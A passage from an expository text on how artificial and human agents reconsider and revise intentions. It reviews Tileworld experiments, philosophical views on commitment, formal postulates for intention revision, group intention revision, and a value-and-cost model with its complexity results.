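Pollack and Ringuette tested their override in a simulated world called Tileworld, where an agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes to score points, while holes appear and disappear at random. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version in which the agent scores just by reaching a hole. Instead of using an override, their agents reconsidered at set points. Cautious agents chose their target again at every step, bold agents only after finishing their current plan, and intermediate agents after a fixed number of steps. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed very fast.

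In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge compared bold and cautious agents on a 20-by-20 grid where each hole was worth 10 points. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each. The world advanced between 1 and 80 steps for each step the agent took, and planning took the agent 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. They scored each agent by the fraction of the available points it collected.

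When planning took no time, the bold agent did better until the world took about 28 steps for each of the agent's, and the cautious agent did better in faster worlds. Holes lasted 240 to 960 world steps, so at that speed a hole stayed open for roughly 9 to 34 of the agent's moves. Crossing the grid takes up to 19 moves, so the advantage switched at about the speed where a hole might well close before an agent reached it. It is less clear why the bold agent did better in slower worlds, since the cautious agent's extra planning took no time. Perhaps the cautious agent lost time by turning aside for nearer holes.

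The cautious agent performed badly when making a plan took four steps, because it made a new plan after every step it walked.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack ran a larger experiment in a richer version of Tileworld, where agents also had to maintain their fuel supply, build stockpiles and match tiles to holes by shape. Her agents used a filter instead of a timetable to decide when to reconsider their intentions. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination.

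In her experiment, the most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The advantage was largest at middling rates. The t statistic for the difference, which measures how large it is relative to chance variation, rose from 1.1 in the slowest world to 7.0 at a rate of 20, then fell to 0.7 at a rate of 60. The difference was not statistically significant at the two extremes.

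Pollack explains the pattern by two opposing effects of ignoring new options. In a slow world, few new options come up and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little. Ignoring them saves more as the world speeds up, but the agent completes only a few tasks in a fast world, so it loses more with each good opportunity it ignores. The same explanation fits Schut and Wooldridge's crossover, since their cautious agent did better only when reconsidering took no time.

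### Letting the agent choose when to think

If the best policy depends on how fast the world changes, a designer can't choose it without knowing that speed in advance. Schut and Wooldridge therefore built a third agent that decides as it runs whether to reconsider its intentions. Following Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, they treated deliberation as an action. The agent deliberates when the expected improvement to its next move outweighs the time deliberation takes, and otherwise acts.

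Calculating these values exactly would take too long, so on the grid Schut and Wooldridge used a rough substitute. The agent keeps going if

distance to its target < average distance to all squares / number of new holes

where it estimates the number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose the average distance is 10. If the agent expects that two new holes have opened, it keeps going when its target is less than 5 steps away and thinks again when it is farther. If it expects five, it keeps going only when the target is less than 2 steps away.

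When planning took no time, this adaptive agent scored higher than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its score fell to about the same as the bold agent's, though it reached that score with far fewer moves.

The agent also reconsidered more often when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while an agent is making a long plan. That is true, but one would also expect an agent to plan less often when planning takes longer. This agent may not have done so because the rule used on the grid has no term for planning time.

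More broadly, Cariani objects that the rule ignores how close the new holes are, and would also ignore their values in a world where those differed. He doubts that such a comparison counts as reasoning about reasoning, since the agent merely reacts to two features of its surroundings. Schut and Wooldridge also worked with Simon Parsons to build a controller that treats the choice between thinking and acting as a Markov decision process in which the agent can't observe everything. Cariani thinks this version raises similar worries.

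These experiments compare policies only with one another. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons wanted to know how far the adaptive agent fell short of optimal play. A complete solution lists the best move for every position of the agent and every arrangement of holes. A 4-by-4 grid has about a million such situations, and a 7-by-7 grid has about 10¹⁶, which is far too many to solve. They therefore used approximations, such as an agent that considers only the three nearest holes.

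On the 7 by 7 grid, this agent outperformed the adaptive agent even when planning took the adaptive agent no time. On a 20 by 20 grid, the adaptive agent did much better than the approximations in worlds that changed slowly and at least as well in worlds that changed quickly. Committing to one target and occasionally reconsidering it is therefore not the best strategy in a small game, but it still works in a game too large to solve.

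Pollack describes Tileworld as deliberately artificial and claims only that filtering works there, which makes it worth trying in more complex systems. The simplified version leaves out two things that matter for correcting mistakes. Its agents see the whole grid accurately and without effort, so they are never wrong about where the holes are. They learn that the world has changed but never that they had misunderstood it, so the experiments concern update, not revision. Also, an agent that changes its target wastes a few steps but disrupts no other plans, its own or anyone else's. The experiments support Bratman's claim that stable intentions save thinking time, but they don't test his other reason for stability, which is coordination.

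In other settings too, commitment is probably more useful when deliberation takes a long time, and somewhat less useful when the world changes very fast. The crossover at 28, however, is specific to the grid size and hole lifetimes used in the experiments.

### Whether an intention is a reason to go on

Suppose the woman is halfway to the station when she starts to wonder whether to take the coach instead. She still has the reasons she had before, such as the price and the journey time. Philosophers disagree about whether her decision to take the train gives her another reason to take it.

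Bratman raised the main objection to the view that intending to do something gives a person a reason to do it. If the view were true, a man with no good reason to burn down his neighbor's shed could give himself one merely by deciding to burn it down. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping.

One could reply that a decision matters only when the other reasons are evenly balanced. If two trains are equally good and the woman has chosen the one from platform 4, it would be odd for her to wander over to platform 5. But by then she usually has ordinary reasons to stay, because she has walked to platform 4 and told her colleague when to expect her. If she had done neither, switching once would do no harm. It would be a problem only if she kept switching until she missed both trains.

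Bratman's later work starts from people who keep switching plans. He argues that they are not governing their own lives over time, and that anyone with a reason to govern herself has a reason to stick with a decision. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later essays, describes his view as requiring a special reason to give up an adopted plan. On this view, the reason to stick with a decision comes from the value of self-government rather than from the mere act of deciding. The view also helps with an arsonist who comes to doubt his grounds, since he can govern himself by changing his mind, but it helps less with one who remains sure of them, because he too governs himself by carrying out his plan.

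John Broome avoids bootstrapping by treating persistence as a requirement of rationality rather than a reason to act. Roughly, someone who intends to do something must either go on intending it or reconsider, unless something has cancelled the intention. The arsonist can meet this requirement by reconsidering and leaving the shed alone, so it gives him no reason to burn it down. But the woman could also meet it by reconsidering the coach every five minutes. Broome's requirement rules out dropping an intention without reconsidering it, but doesn't specify when reconsidering is sensible.

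Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms in order to withstand a temptation she expects to feel later. Suppose a woman resolves in the evening to get up at six to catch a train to a meeting. At six she is tired, and if she reconsiders, she will probably decide that the meeting doesn't matter much. Holton argues that it can be rational for her not to reconsider. She needs no new reason to get up, because her earlier judgement stands as long as she doesn't reconsider it.

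The same habit could keep her in a failing project, as it does many people, unless she can distinguish temptation from information. When she made the resolution, she expected to want to stay in bed at six, but she didn't expect a message that the meeting was yesterday, and a resolution against laziness gives her no reason to ignore it.

Bratman had earlier proposed judging habits of reconsideration, like planning itself, by their overall results. On this view, someone who keeps an intention without stopping to think can be rational even if the habit serves her badly this time. But once the woman does stop to think, and sees that the coach is better, the old objection to rules applies again. Bratman therefore restricted the approach for reflective people, but conjectured that the unrestricted version might suit the design of artificial planners. A designer could then count Rosie as rational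 for installing the worse tube if her override does well across all her repairs.

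## Dropping no more intentions than necessary

The woman can use a coherence test to find out that she can't carry out everything in her diary, but not to find out which entries to cross out. Crossing out all of them would always restore coherence, just as giving up every belief would always restore consistency. AGM rules this out for beliefs by requiring as little change as possible, and several logicians have written postulates that require the same for intentions.

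### Beliefs first, then intentions

In the 2020 theory of van Zee and colleagues, an agent takes in a new strong belief α and a new intention i together, though either may be empty. It does so in two steps:

(SB, I) ∗ (α, i) = (SB ∘ α, I) ⊗ i

In the first step (∘), the agent revises its strong beliefs SB by α, following Katsuno and Mendelzon's six postulates. In the second (⊗), it adds i to its intentions I and removes any intentions that no longer fit.

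The agent ignores its intentions in the first step, which rules out wishful thinking. The woman can't decide that the notice about her train is out of date just because she has to be in the city by noon. In the second step, only her weak beliefs can change.

Five postulates govern the second step. Here I′ is the resulting set of intentions, and "coherent" means coherent with the revised strong beliefs.

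- **P1.** I′ is coherent.
- **P2.** If i is coherent on its own, then i ∈ I′. The agent adopts the new intention if it can, even at the cost of all the old ones.
- **P3.** If I ∪ {i} is coherent, then I ∪ {i} ⊆ I′. If everything fits together, the agent keeps it all.
- **P4.** I′ ⊆ I ∪ {i}. The agent adds nothing except i.
- **P5.** If I′ ⊂ I″ ⊆ I ∪ {i}, then I″ is not coherent. The agent can't put back anything it dropped without losing coherence.

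Van Zee and Doder note that Icard, Pacuit and Shoham had already proposed the first four postulates in 2010. These don't secure minimal change, because an agent could satisfy them and still drop every old intention whenever one caused a conflict, much like the agent that keeps only the new information when it contradicts an old belief. In 2016 van Zee and Doder added P5, which forbids this. P5 also makes P3 redundant, because an agent that dropped an intention from a coherent set could always put it back.

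Suppose Bobby, the household robot, intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1. It then adopts the intention to buy cleaning equipment at time 1. P2 requires it to accept this new intention because it can afford the equipment. But it can't cook at the same time or afford food as well, so it has to drop both old intentions.

In that case only one result is possible, but often there are several. Suppose the woman plans to have coffee with a neighbor at eight, catch the nine o'clock train, attend a meeting at one and have dinner in the city at seven. She learns that the train is not running and that the only bus that would get her there leaves at eight. She can keep either the coffee or both the meeting and the dinner. P5 requires only a set of intentions that she can't add to, so both results satisfy it, even though the second keeps more intentions.

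### An ordering and a selection function

Van Zee and colleagues prove a representation theorem for the two steps together. A method of revision satisfies the six belief postulates and the five intention postulates exactly when there is a plausibility ordering ≤ for each set of strong beliefs, and a selection function γ for each set of intentions, such that

[SB′] = min([α], ≤)

I′ = γ([SB′], i)

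where SB′ is the revised set of strong beliefs. The first line is Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem with one more condition on the ordering. The agent now ranks whole trees of possible courses of events, and all courses in the same tree must tie. The agent therefore can't come to favor one future over another merely because it plans to act that way.

The theorem covers events only up to some fixed time, because Katsuno and Mendelzon's proof requires that a finite sentence can express all of an agent's beliefs. The future has no end, so beliefs about all of it might need an infinitely long sentence. Up to a fixed time, there are only finitely many different trees, so a finite sentence is enough.

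The second line of the theorem is close to a restatement, because the five conditions that the selection function has to meet repeat P1 to P5. The theorem lets a designer replace the belief postulates with a ranking that a program can use, but for intentions it shows only that the agent needs some rule for choosing among the sets that P1 to P5 allow.

The 2010 theory had a representation theorem too, but van Zee and Doder found that its proof was circular. The proof represented an agent's beliefs by the set of courses of events on which those beliefs are true. But whether "it is possible to catch the train" is true on one course of events depends on which others are in the set. The proof therefore seems to work only for beliefs that don't mention what is possible.

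### The dentist

Because P5 applies separately to each revision, an agent can lose an intention by taking in new information one piece at a time. Van Zee and colleagues describe someone who can go to the dentist or stay at work, and afterwards eat out or see a movie. He intends to go to the dentist and then eat out, but learns that he can't eat after seeing the dentist. He also decides to see a movie afterwards.

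If he takes in both at once, the movie replaces the meal. He can still go to the dentist first, so P5 requires him to keep the appointment.

Suppose instead that he first takes in only the belief. He can no longer both go to the dentist and have the meal, so he has to drop one, and the postulates allow him to drop either. Say he cancels the dentist. He then decides to see the movie, which is at the same time as the meal, so he drops the meal too. He ends up with only the movie, though he could have gone to the dentist as well.

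Van Zee and colleagues show that a postulate requiring both procedures to have the same result would conflict with P5. In the second procedure, he has already dropped the appointment by the time he decides on the movie, and P4 forbids him to bring it back. He could recover it if he kept a record of what he had dropped and why, but the theory includes no such record. An agent without one would do well to wait for related news before repairing its plans, if it can.

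### Keeping the earliest intentions

Van Zee and colleagues give one complete rule for choosing. For beliefs, the agent uses Spohn's ranks and changes them by Darwiche and Pearl's rule. For intentions, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the new intention i if it is coherent on its own, and otherwise with nothing.
2. Go through the old intentions from the earliest to the latest.
3. Keep each one that is coherent with everything kept so far.

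In their example, Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 1, and believes that it can afford both, but then learns that it can't. The table shows how its ranks change, where 0 is the most plausible.

| What Bobby can afford | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Either, but not both | 1 | 0 |
| Only the cheaper one | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 3 | 2 |

Bobby now believes that it can afford the food or the equipment, but not both. It considers the food first and keeps the intention to buy it, then finds that it can't also afford the equipment and drops that intention.

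The rule satisfies P5 because removing intentions from a coherent set never makes it incoherent. Any intention the agent rejected clashed with what it had already kept. The final set includes all of that, so the intention still clashes with it. The rule also takes fairly little computation. With ten old intentions, the agent needs at most 11 coherence tests, whereas comparing every subset would involve 1,024 subsets.

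A man who followed this rule would keep his dentist's appointment even if he took in the news in two steps, because the appointment comes before the meal. But revising in steps can still make him drop an intention unnecessarily. Suppose he learns that he can't eat after the dentist, and then decides to stay at work instead of going to the dentist. He first drops the meal to keep the appointment, then drops the appointment too, and is left with only work. If he had considered both changes at once, he would have kept the meal.

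Putting early intentions first has some merit, since the agent has more time to make other arrangements for the later ones. But under this rule, the woman with the eight o'clock bus would keep her coffee and give up both the meeting and the dinner.

### An act the robot never chose

The postulates can also commit an agent to something it never considered. In the bank robbery case, suppose Bobby already intends to buy food when it adopts the intention to buy equipment. Since the robbery makes the two intentions coherent, P3 requires Bobby to keep the first and adopt the second, and so to believe weakly that it will rob a bank.

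A person in this position would probably treat the robbery as a reason not to buy both. Bobby can't, because the postulates let it drop an intention only when its intentions are incoherent. As a remedy, van Zee and colleagues propose a strong belief that Bobby will never rob a bank, which makes the two purchases incoherent. They write that Bobby will then refuse the new intention, to buy the equipment, but this seems to be a slip. Bobby can still afford the equipment on its own, so P2 requires it to adopt that intention and drop the one to buy food.

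The remedy also works one act at a time, so the designer has to think of every unacceptable means in advance.

### Weak belief in place of logical consequence

In these theories an intention is a single action at a single time, and the agent must keep or drop all of it. The agent is also certain of the results of its actions. Van Zee and colleagues suggested that an agent might instead require a high enough probability of being able to carry out its plans, and conjectured that a version of their theorem would still hold.

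Motamed and colleagues developed a theory for uncertain actions in 2024. They combine everything an agent intends into one sentence Φ, which may describe any outcome over time. Given its strong beliefs φ, the agent revises Φ by a new intention Ψ to get Φ •_φ Ψ.

They derive their postulates from Katsuno and Mendelzon's six by two substitutions. They replace "A entails B" with "an agent that intends A weakly believes B", and "A is consistent" with "A is θ-coherent with φ", which requires the agent's probability of achieving A to be greater than θ.

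- **I1.** After the revision, the agent weakly believes Ψ.
- **I2.** If Φ and Ψ together are θ-coherent with φ, the agent has the same weak beliefs as if it simply intended both.
- **I3.** If Ψ is θ-coherent with φ, so is the result.
- **I4.** If two old intentions lead to the same weak beliefs, and two new ones do as well, then so do the results of revising the old by the new.
- **I5.** An agent that revises by Ψ and then simply adds a further intention Ω weakly believes whatever it would intend after revising by Ψ and Ω together.
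- **I6.** The converse of I5 holds if Ω is θ-coherent with the result of revising by Ψ.

Theo intends to go to the concert. When he decides to buy a beer, I1 and I3 require him to end up with a coherent intention that includes the beer. He can't rely on doing both, so he gives up the concert. He now weakly believes that he will still have his $5 tomorrow.

Since the new postulates have the same form as the old ones, Motamed and colleagues could reuse the proof of a representation theorem for beliefs. The ordering now ranks pairs, each consisting of a policy and a set of its outcomes whose total probability exceeds θ. Among the pairs in which it achieves Ψ, the agent selects those that come closest to achieving Φ.

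Probability allows infinitely many possible environments, which causes two problems that van Zee and colleagues did not face. There may be no most plausible environment, because each might be less plausible than another. And if there are most plausible environments, there may be no sentence that describes exactly those. Motamed and colleagues at first rule out both problems by assumption, using results of Falakh and colleagues. But even then a program may be unable to compute the revision.

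They therefore single out a simpler class of methods. The agent has a finite list of ever weaker versions of its old intention, starting with the intention itself. Suppose Theo's list is "hear the band tomorrow" and then "hear the band this month", and that he gets paid next week. When he decides to buy a beer tomorrow, he goes through these steps:

1. He checks that the beer is coherent on its own, which it is.
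2. He tries the beer together with hearing the band tomorrow, which fails.
3. He tries the beer together with hearing the band this month, which passes, so he intends both.

If nothing on the list had passed, he would have kept only the beer. An extra postulate, Iω, characterizes the methods that work this way. It requires each old intention to have a finite set of mutually exclusive alternatives, such that any revision produces the new intention together with one of them. A program can carry out the steps whenever it can compute the list, because it can always decide whether an intention is θ-coherent. But the only upper limit that Motamed and colleagues prove on the memory needed for this decision is very high, an exponential of an exponential of the length of the sentences.

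The list lets an agent keep part of an intention, which it can't do under the 2020 postulates. But someone has to write the list, and I1 to I6 don't require it to be a good one. If the list contains only the old intention itself, the agent drops that whole intention whenever a new one conflicts with any part of it. The six postulates allow this kind of total loss, which P5 forbids.

I1 is also too demanding. It requires an agent to accept even a new intention it cannot carry out, which leaves it with contradictory intentions. Under the 2020 postulates, the agent would ignore the new intention and keep the others. Motamed and colleagues say they want to weaken I1 accordingly.

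A more serious problem arises when a corrected belief undermines an old intention. Suppose Theo intends to go to the concert and to phone his mother, and Stan's news leaves him with almost no chance of getting in. His combined intention is now incoherent, because no policy counts as achieving it. He therefore weakly believes everything about what will happen if he succeeds, since there are no outcomes to rule anything out. The same would be true if he had intended to go to the concert and paint his kitchen, so by I4 he must end up with equivalent intentions in the two cases. This means he can't keep intending to phone his mother merely because he intended to before.

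AGM has the same feature, since all contradictory belief sets are identical and an agent that revises one can't recover what it used to believe. This matters less in AGM, because an agent that starts with consistent beliefs and accepts only consistent news never has a contradictory belief set. But every agent that learns it can't carry out its plans briefly has incoherent intentions. The list-based procedure would work if Theo had a separate list for each combination of intentions, though it would then violate I4. The 2020 theory avoids the problem because it stores intentions as separate entries, just as a belief base stores independent beliefs. Under P5, Theo drops the concert and still phones his mother.

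### Intentions of groups

When people share a calendar, one person's change of plan may upset everyone else's. In *Collective Intention Revision from a Database Perspective*, van Zee, Dastani and colleagues (2014) extended the 2010 model to several agents. They added a store of collective intentions, which records how different agents' intentions depend on one another, and stated postulates and a representation theorem. But they built on the 2010 logic before its flaws were discovered.

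Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2026) proposed a new theory in *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*. A coalition can be any group of agents, including one agent alone, and every coalition has an intention, which may be empty. A joint plan assigns a strategy to every agent.

A set of intentions is weakly coherent if, in some environment compatible with the known facts, a joint plan fulfills all of them. It is strongly coherent if, in addition, each coalition's part of the plan is enough to fulfill that coalition's intention, whatever the other agents do.

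In their example, Alice and Bob are finishing an article. They still need to complete a proof, write the introduction and have a final discussion. They can have the discussion only when the proof and introduction are done, and the discussion completes the article. In each row of the table, Alice and Bob also jointly intend to finish in two steps.

| Alice intends to | Bob intends to | Weakly coherent | Strongly coherent |
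|---|---|---|---|
| Write the proof | Write the introduction | Yes | Yes |
| Write the proof | Write the introduction, then discuss | Yes | No |
| Write the introduction | Write the introduction | No | No |

In the second row, Bob can't be sure of having the discussion because Alice might not write the proof, and in the third row, nobody writes it.

Strong coherence seems too strict in the second row, since Alice does intend to write the proof and Bob has good reason to rely on her. Weak coherence seems too lax between strangers, because one could intend something that is entirely up to the other. Motamed and colleagues suggest an intermediate condition, that each coalition must be able to fulfill its intention as long as the others act on theirs. This is probably closest to how coworkers plan, but the proof of the theorem doesn't extend to it.

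### When several repairs are equally good

Suppose Alice and Bob each intend to book a room for the discussion, and then agree that exactly one of them should. One of them has to drop an intention, but there is no reason to prefer either one. Under the 2020 postulates, a selection function would pick one. Motamed and colleagues, who use an abstract version of this example, let the method return both repairs as alternatives to avoid an arbitrary choice.

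To do this in general, they allow plausibility orderings in which some joint plans are not comparable. Treating such plans as tied would not always work. If a plan that keeps Alice's booking were tied with one that keeps Bob's, any slight improvement to Bob's plan would make it better than Alice's. When the plans are not comparable, a slight improvement to one need not make it better than the other.

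The sixth of the usual postulates requires all plans to be comparable, so Motamed and colleagues replace it with three others. Two of these are based on postulates that Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed for orderings in which some items can't be compared. Here J and J′ are new intentions.

- **I7.** If revising by J also secures J′, and revising by J′ also secures J, then both revisions have equivalent results.
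- **I8.** If the old intentions contain no alternatives, any plan that is acceptable after revising by J and also after revising by J′ is acceptable after revising by "J or J′".
- **IDL.** If the old intentions are themselves a set of alternatives, the agents revise each alternative separately and keep all the results.

They use these to prove that a method is acceptable if and only if it picks out the joint plans that satisfy the new intentions and that no other such plan beats. As in 2020, the theorem covers plans only up to a fixed time. Without that limit, no sentence could describe a plan completely, because there would always be a later moment to describe.

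A group may want to break such deadlocks by giving some members priority. Motamed and colleagues let the group rank sets of coalitions by how important it is to preserve their intentions. When two plans both fit the new intentions, an optional postulate, IPrio, forbids a method from rejecting the plan that preserves a more important set while accepting the one that preserves a less important set. If Alice has priority, she books the room and Bob drops his intention. The group could also give priority to preserving as many coalitions' intentions as possible, or change one core team's plans only as a last resort.

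They also describe a concrete method that compares plans by how long each coalition can follow its old intention before that intention becomes impossible to fulfill. One plan is better than another if no coalition fails sooner under it and at least one fails later. Agents who revise this way drop the latest parts of their old intentions first, much like an agent that gives priority to keeping its earliest intentions.

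The group theory has the same difficulty with Theo's phone call. Its fourth postulate treats all sets of intentions that conflict with the known facts as equivalent, so if new facts alone make the old intentions incoherent, the result of revision can't depend on what those intentions were.

### What the planner has to supply

Van Zee and colleagues open their paper with several versions of Bobby. The last one intends to shop at two o'clock and cook at six. At noon someone tells it to clean the house, which takes three hours. It cleans, so it misses its shopping time and never cooks.

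Their postulates only partly fix this. Bobby accepts the cleaning and drops the shopping at two. It could still shop at three, so cooking at six remains possible and P5 requires Bobby to keep its intention to cook. But shopping at three would be a new intention, which P4 forbids Bobby to add. A separate program, the planner, has to detect that dinner now lacks ingredients and propose another time to shop. Similarly, the woman whose train is not running drops the train and keeps the meeting, but gets no suggestion to take the bus.

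P5 gives bad results when a goal disappears. If the woman learns that the meeting was yesterday, she has to drop her intention to attend it because she no longer can. But she can still catch the nine o'clock train, so P5 requires her to keep intending to catch it. Under P5, the traveler in Grant and colleagues' story would likewise keep his intentions to take a taxi, have lunch at the airport and fly to London, because he could still carry them out.

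A designer could get around this by writing the purpose into the precondition. If the precondition for catching the train is "the train is running and the meeting is today", the woman must drop the intention once she learns the date. The logic allows this, since a precondition may contain more than the action needs. Van Zee and colleagues themselves describe Bobby's plan to cook as resting on the assumption that the dinner guests will come. But the designer would need a separate action, with its own precondition, for each purpose the woman might have in taking the train, such as visiting her sister.

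Van Zee and colleagues agree that goals are central to the problem but say they left them out to simplify the analysis. An agent that used goals to replace failed intentions would do some of the planner's work. It would also have to track which facts stay true after each action, a well-known difficulty in the logic of action.

The postulates also don't account for how much each intention matters. Suppose Dudley intends to pull Nell off the track at noon, and somebody persuades him to buy beer at noon. P2 requires him to give up the rescue, since buying beer is coherent on its own and he can't do both. He can avoid this only by weighing the beer against the rescue before the revision begins, which the theory assumes he has already done. When he chooses which old intentions to keep, a rescue counts no more than a cup of coffee under P5. A selection function could favor the rescue only if it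 had information about value that neither his beliefs nor his intentions contain. Grant and colleagues supply such information by attaching values to desires and costs to actions.

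## Choosing new intentions by value and cost

Grant and colleagues extend an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions with a value for each set of desires it might satisfy and a cost for each set of actions it might take. When something changes, the agent adopts whichever intentions are worth the most after costs. It considers its old intentions only to break ties. Under the postulates for minimal change, by contrast, the agent starts from its old intentions and drops as few as it can.

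### Recipes, values and costs

In this model, an intention is a recipe the agent has selected. A recipe ⟨α, θ⟩ pairs an action α with its result θ. The traveler in Paris has one recipe for reaching Orly airport early by taxi and another for reaching it by bus. Each recipe has a sentence r, meaning "α is possible now, and doing it will make θ true", which the agent may or may not believe.

The traveler wants to be in London, to avoid being hungry, and to have a good meal. The last two are separate goals because a good meal this evening won't stop him being hungry at noon.

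| Desires satisfied | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Not hungry | 35 |
| Good meal | 45 |
| Not hungry, good meal | 70 |
| In London | 1,000 |
| In London, not hungry | 1,035 |
| In London, good meal | 1,060 |
| All three | 1,100 |

The value of a set need not be the sum of its parts, but a set of desires must be worth at least as much as any set that follows from it. Costs need not add up either. The taxi costs 50, the bus 20, the flight 500, food at home or to take out 20, and lunch at the airport 50, but the taxi and the airport lunch together cost only 90. The benefit of a set of intentions I is

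ben(I) = v(goals(I)) − c(actions(I))

where v counts every desire that the agent would believe satisfied if it achieved its goals, and c is the cost of all its intended actions together.

### Five axioms

An agent is rational, on this account, if it satisfies five axioms.

- **A1.** Its beliefs are consistent.
- **A2.** For every intention, it believes that it can do the action and that the action will have the intended result.
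- **A3.** Its intended results are consistent with one another.
- **A4.** It does not already believe that any intended result is true.
- **A5.** No other set of intentions that satisfies A2 to A4 has a higher benefit.

Grant and colleagues call an agent that satisfies the first four conditions weakly rational. A2 is stricter than Shoham's condition on preconditions, which an agent with no information about tickets could meet. But most of the difference from the earlier theories comes from A5.

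Suppose bad weather prevents the traveler from flying to London. He can still take a taxi to Orly and have lunch there, so under the postulate against dropping intentions unnecessarily (P5) he would keep both intentions. Under A5 he drops them, because the taxi and the lunch cost 90 and satisfy desires worth only 70. He eats at home instead, for a benefit of 15. Likewise, the woman whose meeting was yesterday would not take the train if the ticket costs something and the journey gets her nothing else she wants.

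### A promise of dinner

The traveler first plans to take the taxi, have lunch at the airport and fly. This plan satisfies all three desires at a cost of 590, so its benefit is 510. Taking the bus and bringing food would cost only 540, but he would miss the good meal and the benefit would be 495, so he chooses the taxi.

Then his friend in London calls and promises to take him to a fine restaurant when he arrives. He now believes that if he gets to London he will have a good meal.

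| Plan | Cost | Benefit before the call | Benefit after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, lunch at the airport, flight | 590 | 510 | 510 |
| Bus, take-out food, flight | 540 | 495 | 560 |
| Eat at home, bus, flight | 540 | 495 | 560 |
| Bus and flight, no food | 520 | 480 | 540 |

He drops the taxi and the lunch because he can now do better by 50, even though the taxi is still available, the airport still serves lunch, and the taxi plan is worth as much as before.

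When several sets of intentions are equally beneficial, the agent chooses the one that shares the most intentions with its old set. If sets are still tied, it chooses the one with the fewest intentions. Neither rule breaks the tie here, because the two best plans both contain three intentions and keep only the flight. Grant and colleagues therefore assume that he picks the take-out food.

The example has a logical flaw. The result of the flight recipe is "if he is at the airport, he gets to London", and in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. The traveler believes he is not at the airport, so he already believes this conditional, and under A4 he cannot intend the flight. He also already believes "if I am in London, I have a good meal", because he believes he is not in London. AGM revision by something the agent already believes changes nothing, so strictly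 the friend's promise should have no effect. Dated sentences would avoid both problems, since he can believe that he is not at the airport now without believing that he won't be there at noon, but the model doesn't represent time. The figures still show how the theory is meant to work.

### Stability as a tie-break

Bratman holds that intentions are normally stable, but in this model an existing intention affects the choice only when two options have exactly the same benefit. Suppose that, before the friend calls, the bus fare falls from 20 to 5. The taxi and bus plans now both have a benefit of 510, and the traveler keeps the taxi plan because that leaves his intentions unchanged. If the fare falls to 4, he switches to the bus.

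Grant and colleagues give two reasons for staying close to the old intentions. Small changes take less effort, and they make it easier for other people to predict what the agent will do. The model gives these benefits weight only when there is a tie, though one would expect them to outweigh a saving of 1.

A designer could include some of them in the costs. If the traveler has already paid for the taxi, taking it costs him nothing more. After the friend's call, his best plan would be to take the taxi, bring food and fly, for a benefit of 580. But he would keep the taxi because it had become cheap, not because he had intended to take it. Someone would also have to change the cost by hand, since the agent's costs stay fixed when it adds a belief.

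Pollack contrasted the "continual optimisation" that decision theory seems to imply with agents that commit to their intentions and seldom reconsider them. Grant and colleagues place their own model somewhere between the two, but it seems much closer to continual optimisation, because the agent has to find the best intentions again after every change in its beliefs. If an agent could do this instantly, and its plans affected nobody else, there would seem to be nothing wrong with switching for a gain of 50. But for most agents, finding the best intentions takes a lot of work.

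### How hard it is to find the best intentions

The obvious method is to list every set of recipes, discard the sets that break an axiom, and compare the benefits of the rest. The full version of the Paris example has eight recipes, so there are 256 sets, and each additional recipe doubles that number.

Grant and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a weakly rational agent's intentions are sub-optimal, meaning that another permitted set has a higher benefit. A problem is in NP if one can quickly check a proposed solution, which here means checking that a proposed set is permitted and has a higher benefit. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found such a method. The proof counts each revision of beliefs as a single step, so the difficulty lies in choosing the intentions.

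The proof turns a standard NP-complete problem, satisfiability, into a choice of intentions. In satisfiability, one has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the letters in a formula makes the whole formula true. Take the formula "(x or y) and (not-x or y)". The agent's situation is as follows:

1. For each letter, it has one action that makes the letter true and one that makes it false.
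2. For each bracket, it has a desire, which it can satisfy by any action that makes the bracket true.
3. Satisfying all these desires together is worth 1, and satisfying only some of them is worth nothing.
4. Making the same letter both true and false costs 1, and everything else is free.
5. It starts with no intentions, and so with a benefit of 0.

The agent can do better than 0 only by satisfying every desire without making any letter both true and false, which is possible exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. In this case, making y true is enough. A fast way to detect sub-optimal intentions would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

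Several sets of intentions may be equally good, so one can also ask whether a particular intention belongs to all of them. Grant and colleagues state that this is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether no assignment makes a formula true. Their printed proof seems to show instead that it is at least as hard as deciding whether some assignment does, but a small change to the construction gives the result they state. In the changed version, satisfying all the brackets is worth 2, and making the same letter both true and false now costs 2. There is also a new fallback action, which is worth 1 and costs nothing on its own, but costs 2 if the agent does anything else as well. The fallback then belongs to every optimal set exactly when no assignment makes the formula true.

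The same difficulty arises when an agent wants to know whether some news will commit it to a given intention. Restricting the language in which the agent expresses its beliefs doesn't help much. Grant and colleagues describe an agent with only two desires and two actions, and a single change of belief can lead it to intend neither action, either one, or both. An agent with many recipes therefore needs a policy on when to look for better intentions, which the model doesn't provide.

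### Intentions imposed from outside

Sometimes an agent has to adopt an intention because someone else tells it to. The new intention may not be the best choice given what the agent believes and wants, so something else may have to change to make it the best. Grant and colleagues describe four basic ways to make this change and assume that whoever gives the instruction also says which to use. In the table, the traveler starts with the bus plan and take-out food, with a benefit of 560.

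| What may change besides the intentions | Instruction | New benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | His wife asks him to eat at home instead of taking food out | 560 |
| Beliefs | His wife asks him to buy their son a birthday present at the airport | 580 |
| Costs | His boss tells him to take a taxi, and the company pays | 580 |
| Desires | His boss tells him to phone a customer to arrange a meeting | 1,610 |

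If nothing else may change, the agent can accept the intention only when it belongs to a set as good as the current one. Eating at home qualifies because it costs the same as taking food out.

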